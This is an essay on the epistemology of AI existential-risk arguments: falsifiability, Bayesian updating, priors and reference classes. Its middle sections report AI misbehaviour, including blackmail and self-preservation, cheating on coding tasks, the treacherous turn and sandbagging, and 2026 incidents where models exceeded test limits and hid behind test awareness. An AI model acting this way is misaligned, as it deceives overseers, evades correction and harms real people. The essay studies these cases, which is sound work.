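This reply is persuasive if intermediate systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones. If a system misbehaves only once it is capable enough to succeed, people will draw the wrong lesson from the intermediate systems that came before it. Choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that makes the best comparison, is a separate problem.

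Finally, there is theoretical argument. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so capable systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. An argument of this kind is not strictly evidence, because it is not an observation, but people can use it to work out which observations to expect if a hypothesis is true.

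A theoretical argument with many steps can mislead. Barrett and colleagues divide Yudkowsky and Soares's case into four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it will not be aligned with human survival, that it will overpower human control, and that the first fatal failure will be final. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A reader who finds each claim likely may come away much more confident than that. Conversely, a critic can make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability.

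People can agree about present facts and still disagree about existential risk from AI. *Why They Disagree* compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about that risk, taken from interviews on a popular podcast. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, but the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. More facts about today's systems will therefore settle little until each side says which facts would contradict its theory.

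### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will destroy humanity, and complained that its believers had no good answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the same charge in more detail against Yudkowsky and Soares. The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, and open their essay by saying that people tell them their work will destroy the world. They stand to lose money if the public agrees, just as Clifford's shipowner stood to lose money if anyone inspected his ship. This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

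Barnett and colleagues ask only that predictions about an unfriendly superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They say it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence. They call a theory of how AI systems acquire their motives "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have since maintained that their theory was compatible with both. This objection is better than the first premise of the sceptical argument because indirect evidence could answer it.

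Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some. In an online appendix to their book, they give six lines of evidence that AI systems have strange drives which only mostly coincide with being helpful. As Barnett and colleagues quote them, these are:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left itself messages.
- Models from several developers chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
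- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. They contrast this theory with one they attribute to AI companies, that "it's easy to make AIs nice".

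Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence for a third theory. They argue that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was human, so the behaviour fits "human drives" better than alien ones. They add that it is rare, since most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people.

Both sides may be right, because they are arguing against different theories. Regular cheating is more likely if developers find it hard to make AI systems behave well than if they find it easy, so it is evidence against the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the companies. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems have alien drives or human ones. A system that learned from human writing would probably misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever was going on inside it, so the six lines of evidence fit both possibilities.

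Human drives are less comforting than the critics suggest. The critics argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans. But their own example of a human with recognisable drives is Hitler, and the prospect of a person with unlimited power is frightening enough to explain why constitutions limit power.

The point about rarity is stronger. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so anyone who looks for the worst conversations will find dreadful ones, whichever theory is true. A list of bad cases is therefore weak evidence unless someone reports how many cases they searched, or how often the behaviour occurs under given conditions. Of the six items, the coding tasks come closest to this standard, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe the cheating as regular.

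They also point out that AI systems behave in very alien ways when users give them bizarre inputs designed to defeat their training. The critics answer that there is no reason to expect people with hostile intent to be choosing a superintelligence's inputs. That is fair, but even without hostile intent, a superintelligence would meet plenty of situations that its developers had not trained it for.

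### The coworker's cookies

The evidence on the other side is the billions of conversations in which AI systems behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares give these conversations little weight. They argue that a chatbot's claim to be friendly reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it made that claim. They add that many goals could lead a system to act nicely in some situations, and that most of those goals would produce terrible results if a far more powerful system pursued them.

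Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anyone. Suppose a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be a kindness or part of a plot to poison everyone. There are many possible motives for sharing food, and perhaps most of them are not generous. But without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, the plot is implausible. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of the idea that AI systems are hiding murderous plans.

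Now suppose the office fired anyone who arrived without cookies. Bringing cookies would then be very weak evidence of generosity. A chatbot's kind behavior after training is closer to this case, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it is weak evidence of kindness. But the critics are right that it gives no reason to suspect malice, just as the cookies would give no reason to suspect poison. The case for danger therefore has to rest on something else.

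People trust a coworker's cookies mainly because of what they know about coworkers. Millions of coworkers have brought in food, and almost none have poisoned it. They also have similar feelings to everyone else in the office, and they fear prison. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The cookies argument is therefore mostly about the starting probability of malice, and it will persuade people who already think AI systems are much like colleagues.

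### Untestable compared with what?

Defenders of the pessimists can answer the charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable by asking which rival view the critics are comparing it with. Twenty years ago, many people thought that machines would never converse, write programs or carry out long tasks on their own. Pessimists who expected general-purpose AI agents disagreed with them and turned out to be right. But an optimist who also expected such agents, and thought that people would manage them, would have made the same prediction, so its success does not support the pessimist over this optimist.

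If the pessimist's theory makes no distinctive predictions about present systems, neither does the optimist's. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to keep broadly human motives as they become more powerful, and people to notice problems in time. No test of a present system can establish either prediction. A critic who rejects the pessimist's theory as unfalsifiable would have to reject these predictions too.

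The fact that optimists and pessimists both lack direct evidence doesn't justify extreme confidence on either side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a very definite title. Someone who understands minds well enough to be nearly certain how superintelligence would behave should be able to make a precise and surprising prediction about the next chatbot, just as an astronomer who is certain that an asteroid will hit can say where to point a telescope tonight. If the pessimist can't, that is a good reason to doubt the certainty, but not to be certain of the opposite or to treat a credence of 10% as unscientific.

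A related dispute concerns missing evidence. El Louadi argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that some theorists predict, should have made people more sceptical of near-term catastrophe. Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the claim made it probable that someone would have found the evidence by now. An empty doormat is evidence against a neighbour's claim that a parcel arrived this morning, but not against her claim that a letter is on its way from Australia. The theory of an intelligence explosion predicts one only after AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, so its absence in 1995 was not evidence against the theory. If AI systems take over most of this research and progress does not speed up, the absence will count against the theory much more.

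Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about motives. They write that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that they would. Whether the theory predicts this depends on which version of it is meant. If alien motives show themselves whenever a system meets a new situation, millions of peaceful conversations are strong evidence against the theory. If such motives stay hidden until a system is strong enough to win, the conversations are only weak evidence against it, but blackmail and cheating by weak systems are also only weak evidence for it, because a patient schemer would have avoided them. Yudkowsky and Soares could hold a mixed view, on which weak systems slip up and strong ones do not, but they would have to say roughly when the slips should stop, which would open their theory to refutation.

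### How far a result should move a credence

Numbers help to show how much an observation of this kind is worth. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Suppose someone has a credence of 20% that alignment is hard, in the sense that ordinary training will not achieve it for superintelligence. Researchers then find that a new model cheats on some tests. This person thinks that the finding had a probability of 0.8 if alignment is hard and 0.6 if it is easy, since even an easy problem leaves some flaws in early models. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and the starting odds are 1 to 4:

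4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a credence of 25%, so the finding is modest evidence. If the researchers had looked and found no cheating, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, which would have lowered the odds to 1 to 8 and the credence to about 11%. The clean result would have changed this person's credence more than the bad one did because it was less expected. Anyone who would worry more after a bad result has to worry at least slightly less after a good one.

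Six findings of the same strength can raise the credence a lot if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether alignment is hard or easy, learning of one finding doesn't change the probability of the others. Their combined ratio is then (4/3)⁶, or about 5.6, which brings the odds to about 1.4 to 1 and the credence to about 58%. But the findings may share a cause. If one fault in a common training method always produces all six, the last five add nothing to the first, and the credence stays at 25%. If two independent faults each produce three findings, the credence reaches about 31%.

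A long list of incidents, whether alarming or reassuring, can be worth little more than one incident if they are not independent. A company's thousand clean tests, for example, are not independent if they all share the same blind spot. The six lines of evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares are probably only partly independent. They come from several companies, but these companies train their models in broadly similar ways on much of the same text.

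### When good behaviour cannot reassure

*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) describes a precedent for this dispute in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no purpose, and that the world contains such suffering, for example when a deer burns to death unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to conclude that suffering has no purpose just because it seems to have none, since a being as far above us as God might have reasons we cannot imagine.

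Danaher saw the same reasoning in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a new AI system could behave well through many tests in a closed environment and still not be safe to release. An unfriendly system might realise that people were testing it, behave well until nobody could stop it, and then turn on them. He called this the treacherous turn.

Critics of sceptical theism say it proves too much. Someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist can't rule out that helping would frustrate some greater good. Danaher argued that the treacherous turn has a similar problem. Bostrom thought a system might also hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose. If so, Danaher wrote, perhaps Google's self-driving car was already a superintelligence waiting to act.

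One can take this as a sign that something is wrong with Bostrom's idea. We trust that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has, though philosophers have shown that this does not strictly follow, and engineers trust well-tested machines in the same way. Or one can accept Bostrom's idea and conclude that he was not worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research and hope it is not already too late. Danaher did not choose between these conclusions, but he thought the debate needed a standard for deciding which mere possibilities to take seriously.

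Likelihood ratios supply part of that standard. If a treacherous system and a harmless one would both be certain to pass a test, the ratio is 1, and passing is no evidence. Danaher's dilemma follows only in this extreme case. Suppose instead that a dangerous system would pass a test 95% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. Someone who starts out 20% confident that the system is dangerous should become about 19% confident after a pass and about 56% confident after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently give bad behaviour much more weight than good behaviour, but anyone who admits that the test could have caught something has to give good behaviour some weight.

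Researchers can also study how well AI systems recognise a test and hide their abilities. Bostrom himself described a moment before a system has learned to conceal its plans, when people might catch it forming the idea. In 2015 such concealment was a thought experiment, and Danaher could use a self-driving car as an absurd example, but by 2026 researchers were using data to argue about it.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

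*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Such cases were therefore very rare, although few of those transcripts would have given a model the same opportunity.

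Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The worst case involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first took the model's statements as a guide to its beliefs, and later wrote that it should not have done so.

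These incidents are evidence that it is hard to teach a model where to stop. They are much weaker evidence of a hidden plan to harm people, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done. People often talk themselves into believing that a convenient action is harmless, so Barnett and colleagues could also cite the incidents in support of their view. The four results are not independent, because one company made all the models and one outside partner built all the exercises.

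The later evidence was partly reassuring. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that training on a wider range of examples of good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. This is the kind of correction Barnett and colleagues expect. But Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected the problem. It was also cautious about the newer models' results, because those models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

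The same difficulty arose in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Good test results are a guide to behaviour elsewhere if the cause is training, but may not be if it is awareness.

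AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. The model may have behaved well anyway, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. But this awareness makes a clean record less informative. It also means that recognising the test, the first step of Bostrom's treacherous turn, no longer requires superintelligence.

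Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models might be aware of tests more often than the company believes, might have hidden abilities, and might change suddenly in their abilities and tendencies as they grow larger. Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as of July as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

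Jurkovic and colleagues expected Anthropic's models to be safe because the models' capabilities were limited. For superintelligence, that reason matters more than the verdict, because it will weaken as the models improve. They did not show that more capable models from Anthropic would be dangerous. But if a lion cub is safe to handle only because it is small, its good record is no guide to whether the adult will be safe.

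Predicting catastrophe from these findings requires several further assumptions. The faults would have to persist in much more capable systems, although greater capability might help a system understand what people want. Developers would have to fail to correct the faults in time, despite the progress that Anthropic reports. A system with these faults would also have to be able to overpower everyone who tried to stop it, and no incident in 2026 came close to testing that. Predicting safety from the same findings requires assuming that corrections which work on today's models will work on superintelligence, that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, and that no dangerous change will arrive too suddenly for anyone to notice. Anthropic thinks that current training can probably fix the specific faults it found, but calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved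 problem.

The first premise is therefore false if it means that no observation so far is evidence about superintelligence. The cheating, the recklessness and the improvement in newer models all have likelihood ratios that differ from 1, though probably not by much, and they do not all favour the same outcome. A sceptic can reasonably say that this evidence is too weak to support confidence in either outcome. Barrett and colleagues recommend developing or deploying AI systems gradually, so that each stage provides better evidence about the next. This works only if the stages are close enough together that each resembles the next.

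Some of the evidence already exists but is not public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to confidential material on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, and outsiders can't try because they haven't seen it.

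## Where starting probabilities come from

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change, but not where it should start. When something has happened often, people can set this starting probability, or prior, by counting past cases. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so people have to set a prior by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities, borrowing a frequency from events that seem similar, or splitting the question into smaller ones that look easier. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews methods of this kind and finds that each has advantages and disadvantages, and none is uniquely best.

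### Equal shares for every possibility

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give each the same credence. This works for dice. The six faces are alike in every way that affects how the die lands, so each gets 1/6.

If each possible future gets the same probability, the starting estimate of AI risk depends on how one divides up the future. If the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the risk is 50%. If there are a hundred possibilities and only one is catastrophic, the risk is 1%, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

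The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed how hard it can be to find a natural way to divide the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with an edge of 1 cm has faces of 1 cm², and the faces can be as large as 4 cm², so if every area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Volumes can be as large as 8 cm³, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer one of these answers.

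The same thing happens with AI when the unknown is a rate. Suppose someone assumes only that the risk of catastrophe in each decade of a century, given survival until then, is the same. If they treat every value of the risk for the whole century as equally likely, the average is 50%. The chance of surviving all ten decades is (1 − r)¹⁰, where r is the risk per decade. If they instead treat every value of r as equally likely, that chance averages 1/11, so the risk for the century is about 91%.

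Real people's guesses also depend on the scale. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey of American college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to guess close to numbers one has just seen or is used to seeing. At least one of the two medians must be far off, but we can't tell which from the survey.

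Indifference is therefore safe only when someone has a reason, like the symmetry of a die, to regard the possibilities as equally likely, which means they are no longer completely ignorant.

### Borrowed frequencies

Insurers avoid the problem by using a reference class, such as drivers of the same age in the same city. Choosing the class still takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurance company. The choice is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly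 accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, showed that two reference classes can lead to very different starting probabilities. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. But a more intelligent species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the less intelligent species has always died out.

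A rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such records into probabilities. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the inventions this is 1/102, or about 1%. For the hominins it is 13/14, or about 93%.

If the observed frequency of an event is zero, using it as the starting probability means no evidence can ever raise the estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that any estimate should start there. Taken literally, this would leave someone certain of surviving even as they watched an asteroid approach. Laplace's rule avoids the problem, but only by treating every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, which again applies the principle of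 indifference.

Both records are less clear than they look. The record of inventions could not have included one that ended humanity, because nobody would be alive to count it, and philosophers disagree about how much reassurance such a record offers. The fossils don't establish Alexander's claim that each hominin species wiped out the one before. Some older species lived alongside newer ones for a very long time, modern humans had children with Neanderthals, and in most cases nobody knows why the older species disappeared. It would be more accurate to say that each species outlasted the one before. The dozen cases also all come from one family of animals that competed for the same land and food.

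Choosing between the two classes is a more basic difficulty, because it means deciding whether superintelligence is more like a printing press or a rival species, which is much of what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about. They could compromise by weighting the classes, but they would then have to agree on the weights. With 90% of the weight on inventions and 10% on hominins, the prior is about 10%, almost all of it from the hominins.

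Better data would not necessarily help. titotal took a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern, and extended that pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern had held over a thousandfold increase in deaths, and the estimate depends on it holding over a further ten-millionfold increase. If the pattern, drawn as a line on a graph, bent downwards very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

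### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's reply

Alexander was replying to *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, by the economist Tyler Cowen (2023). Cowen argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom, and thought every specific scenario pretty unlikely. He considered existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine. He supported alignment research and had funded some of it, but concluded that "we should take the plunge".

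Alexander called Cowen's argument the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, and he tried three versions.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely threaten to kill everyone, and that an uncertain argument is too weak to move anyone far from that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. No such ship has ever killed anyone, because none has come, and it would be strange to find this comforting. He then offers hominins as an alternative to inventions for setting the base rate. His reply succeeds against this version of Cowen's argument, because Cowen gives no reason to prefer one base rate to the other. Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press assume that AI belongs with the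 inventions.

Or Cowen may have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. Alexander answers with a list of what the aliens might be, such as missionaries, scientists, or traders who need uranium. Counting each possibility equally, one could extend the list until the chance that they kill everyone fell below 0.5%, but the possibilities are not equally likely or equally specific. Any detailed story of how AI destroys humanity is improbable, and Cowen is right to distrust people who are carried away by one. But the chance of catastrophe includes all of those stories. Fifty mutually exclusive stories, each with a 0.5% chance, would give a total of 25%.

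On the last reading, anything nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, and treated that as a reason to relax. This reading is the least fair of the three, because Cowen calls the risk distant and not zero. But Alexander reasonably asks how distant, since the word could mean 1%, 5% or his own estimate of 33%, and these might justify very different precautions.

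All three readings are attempts to find a probability in Cowen's essay, but its best argument, which Alexander does not quote, does not depend on one. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only a period of American dominance and slow technological change, and that period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. A country that holds back still faces an unknown future, possibly one in which China leads, and gets nothing in return. If people know equally little about where either choice leads, they may as well choose based on the benefits they can foresee. Cowen adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working society, so people who reason about the future at length will become more pessimistic whether or not it is justified.

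This argument is serious and isn't the fallacy that Alexander describes, but it depends on people being about equally ignorant of both roads. Cowen also relies on his own medium-term forecasts, which he says no one is good at making. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, AI to help with other existential risks and perhaps to prolong American dominance, and international cooperation to fail. If ordinary evidence entitles him to these forecasts, it may entitle other people to a forecast of danger. His position is more defensible in the description of a later interview in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*: those who worry about AI need a more convincing case, and are too ready to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. One can accept this claim about who bears the burden of proof without being radically agnostic.

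### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% probability. His example is the claim that bloxors are greeblic, which uses two words he made up. Anyone who gives another number, he says, is relying on more than their uncertainty and has to present a specific case.

Now suppose someone adds that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, morfic or tarnic. We have no more reason to believe one of these than another, but if each got 50%, the total would be 150%. Alexander could answer that we have learned something and that the right figure is now a third. This is fair, but it means that the original 50% also relied on more than uncertainty, because it came from dividing the possibilities into "greeblic" and "not greeblic".

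The rule is even less useful for sentences in ordinary English. titotal imagines asking Ed, a friend who knows almost nothing about volcanoes, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed has overestimated the risk by a factor of about 700. Someone who knows very little about a subject can still know that most dramatic events do not happen in a given period.

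Alexander doesn't apply his rule to AI. He says his 33% comes from thinking about the question a lot, and he mainly wants Cowen to do the same. He is right that optimists can't infer a low probability from "nobody knows", but a pessimist who says "nobody knows, so call it 50%" makes the same mistake.

### Breaking the question into steps

People can estimate the probability of catastrophe by guessing several probabilities and multiplying them, instead of guessing a single number. Cappelen and colleagues do this with four ways humanity could survive: a scientific barrier, a ban, AI systems with harmless goals, or reliable detection of dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so they multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

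Someone who gives each way of surviving a 50% chance gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, for the risk of destruction. At 10% each the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. This optimist and pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each way of surviving, but by a factor of 6,561 on the risk. (On the chance of survival they differ less than threefold, since one puts it at 99.99% and the other at about 34%.)

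Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that humanity would survive if it did arrive. They consider this quite a strong attitude, though many engineers would call 75% modest for a problem that people have every reason to solve. Their figures also cover a few thousand years and count a drastic loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they aren't directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100. Even a risk of 0.1% per decade adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years.

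As with the hundred futures, the risk we get from the seemingly moderate 50% also depends on how we count the steps. If we merge the last two ways of surviving into one, "people stay safe from powerful AI", and give it 50% like the others, the risk doubles to 12.5%. If we split the original four into eight, each at 50%, the risk falls to 0.4%.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can understate a risk when the steps tend to go wrong together. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual winner, a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that will help with the fifth.

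Safeguards against AI could fail together too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each of the four safeguards has a 20% chance of failing in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one. Each fails half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. But the chance is actually (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 21%, nearly all of it from the careless world. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, since each estimate is supposed to assume that the earlier safeguards have already failed. But people have to imagine those failures properly when they make their estimates. For example, if companies were racing so hard that no ban was possible, they would probably hurry their safety tests as well.

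Leaving out a possibility also skews the estimate, in a direction that depends on whether the steps describe survival or disaster. Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, so a missing one makes their estimate of the risk too high. They mention several unusual possibilities, including a stalemate between hostile AI systems and repeated good luck, but mostly treat them as special cases of the main four. If there were a fifth way, with a 20% chance of working when the others had failed, each of their risk totals would fall by a fifth. An analyst who lists the steps to a disaster will get a figure that is too low if there are other routes to it. For example, a chain of events that ends with an AI system seizing power leaves out the possibility of terrorists using an obedient one.

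The choice between these two formats affects who bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues say that theirs puts it on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. A list of steps to disaster puts it on the pessimists.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

Many people would say that they don't know what the risk is, only that it is probably tiny and might be large. Suppose someone has a credence of 90% that the risk is 0.1% and of 10% that it is 20%. The median, the value in the middle of the range when each possibility counts according to its credence, is 0.1%. The mean is

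0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

which is about twenty times higher.

Expected value uses the mean. Suppose 900 planets each face a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and another 100 each face a 20% risk. On average, catastrophe will strike 0.9 planets in the first group and 20 in the second, or 20.9 in all. An insurer that could not tell the groups apart and charged every planet for a 0.1% risk would soon be bankrupt. Someone who says "the risk is most likely 0.1%" is correct, but would be wrong to plan as if 0.1% were the only possibility, because more than 95% of the expected loss comes from the possibility this person considers unlikely.

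For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay competition entry, the health economist Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave 18.7%. Bates then drew one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the product tiny and even an answer of 100% to another step can't raise it. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

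Critics objected to the average behind this last figure. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, multiplying the n values together and taking the nth root instead of adding them and dividing by n. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. In the example of the 1,000 planets, the geometric mean of the odds would give a risk of about 0.17%, and the insurer would still go bankrupt. Bates appealed to respectable arguments for using a geometric mean to combine different people's forecasts of the same event. But once someone has settled on the possible risks and how likely each one is, the ordinary mean is the right figure for a decision about expected losses.

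A second objection is that randomly mixing different people's answers can understate the average risk. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps a 20% probability and a pessimist gives each 90%. The optimist's total is less than 0.01% and the pessimist's is 53%, so if both are equally likely to be right, the risk is about 27%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.8%, because most of the resulting combinations are pessimistic about some steps and optimistic about others. In reply, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, and the ordinary mean rose to about 17%.

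So 1.6% is not a good risk estimate to base a decision on, even for someone who trusts the survey. Bates is still right about the more general point that if the world is probably quite safe but possibly very dangerous, finding out which is very valuable, since the best policy might be mild in one case and drastic in the other. Bates also thought that most measures that were worthwhile before the essay would still be worthwhile at 1.6%.

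The mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the high end of the range, where a mistake distorts it most. titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that ranking risks makes this worse. Suppose one threat has a real probability of 0.25% and another of 1%, and a researcher estimates them at 2% and 1.1%. The first now looks like the bigger danger only because of the error. The top threat on a long list probably ranks there partly because it was overestimated, and the less anyone knows about a threat, the larger the overestimate can be.

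titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and whose estimates are usually within a factor of 100 of the truth. In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top threat about 60,000 times. The size of this figure depends on an assumption that nearly all threats are minute, which titotal borrowed from the pattern of earthquakes, wars and similar disasters and admits is "not a super strong argument". That assumption is itself a prior. The simulation therefore can't show that AI risk is small, but anyone who came to worry about AI because it topped a list of speculative dangers has a reason to lower their estimate.

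### Whether the same evidence allows different priors

None of these methods picks out a single correct prior, but some philosophers think there is one. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to any claim, so if two people with the same evidence have different credences, at least one of them is irrational. Richard Feldman, who co-wrote the standard modern account of evidentialism, has defended a version of this thesis. Permissivists hold that several different credences can be rational given the same evidence.

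Roger White gave a well-known argument for uniqueness in 2005. If the evidence permitted both believing and disbelieving a claim, a person could just as well choose by taking one of two pills, each of which produces one of the beliefs. But that doesn't seem a sensible way to find out whether a defendant is guilty. Permissivists reply that people weigh evidence by their own standards. One juror may care more about simple explanations and another about explanations that cover every detail. Each has a reason to follow their own standards, and a pill might give them a belief that is probably false by those standards.

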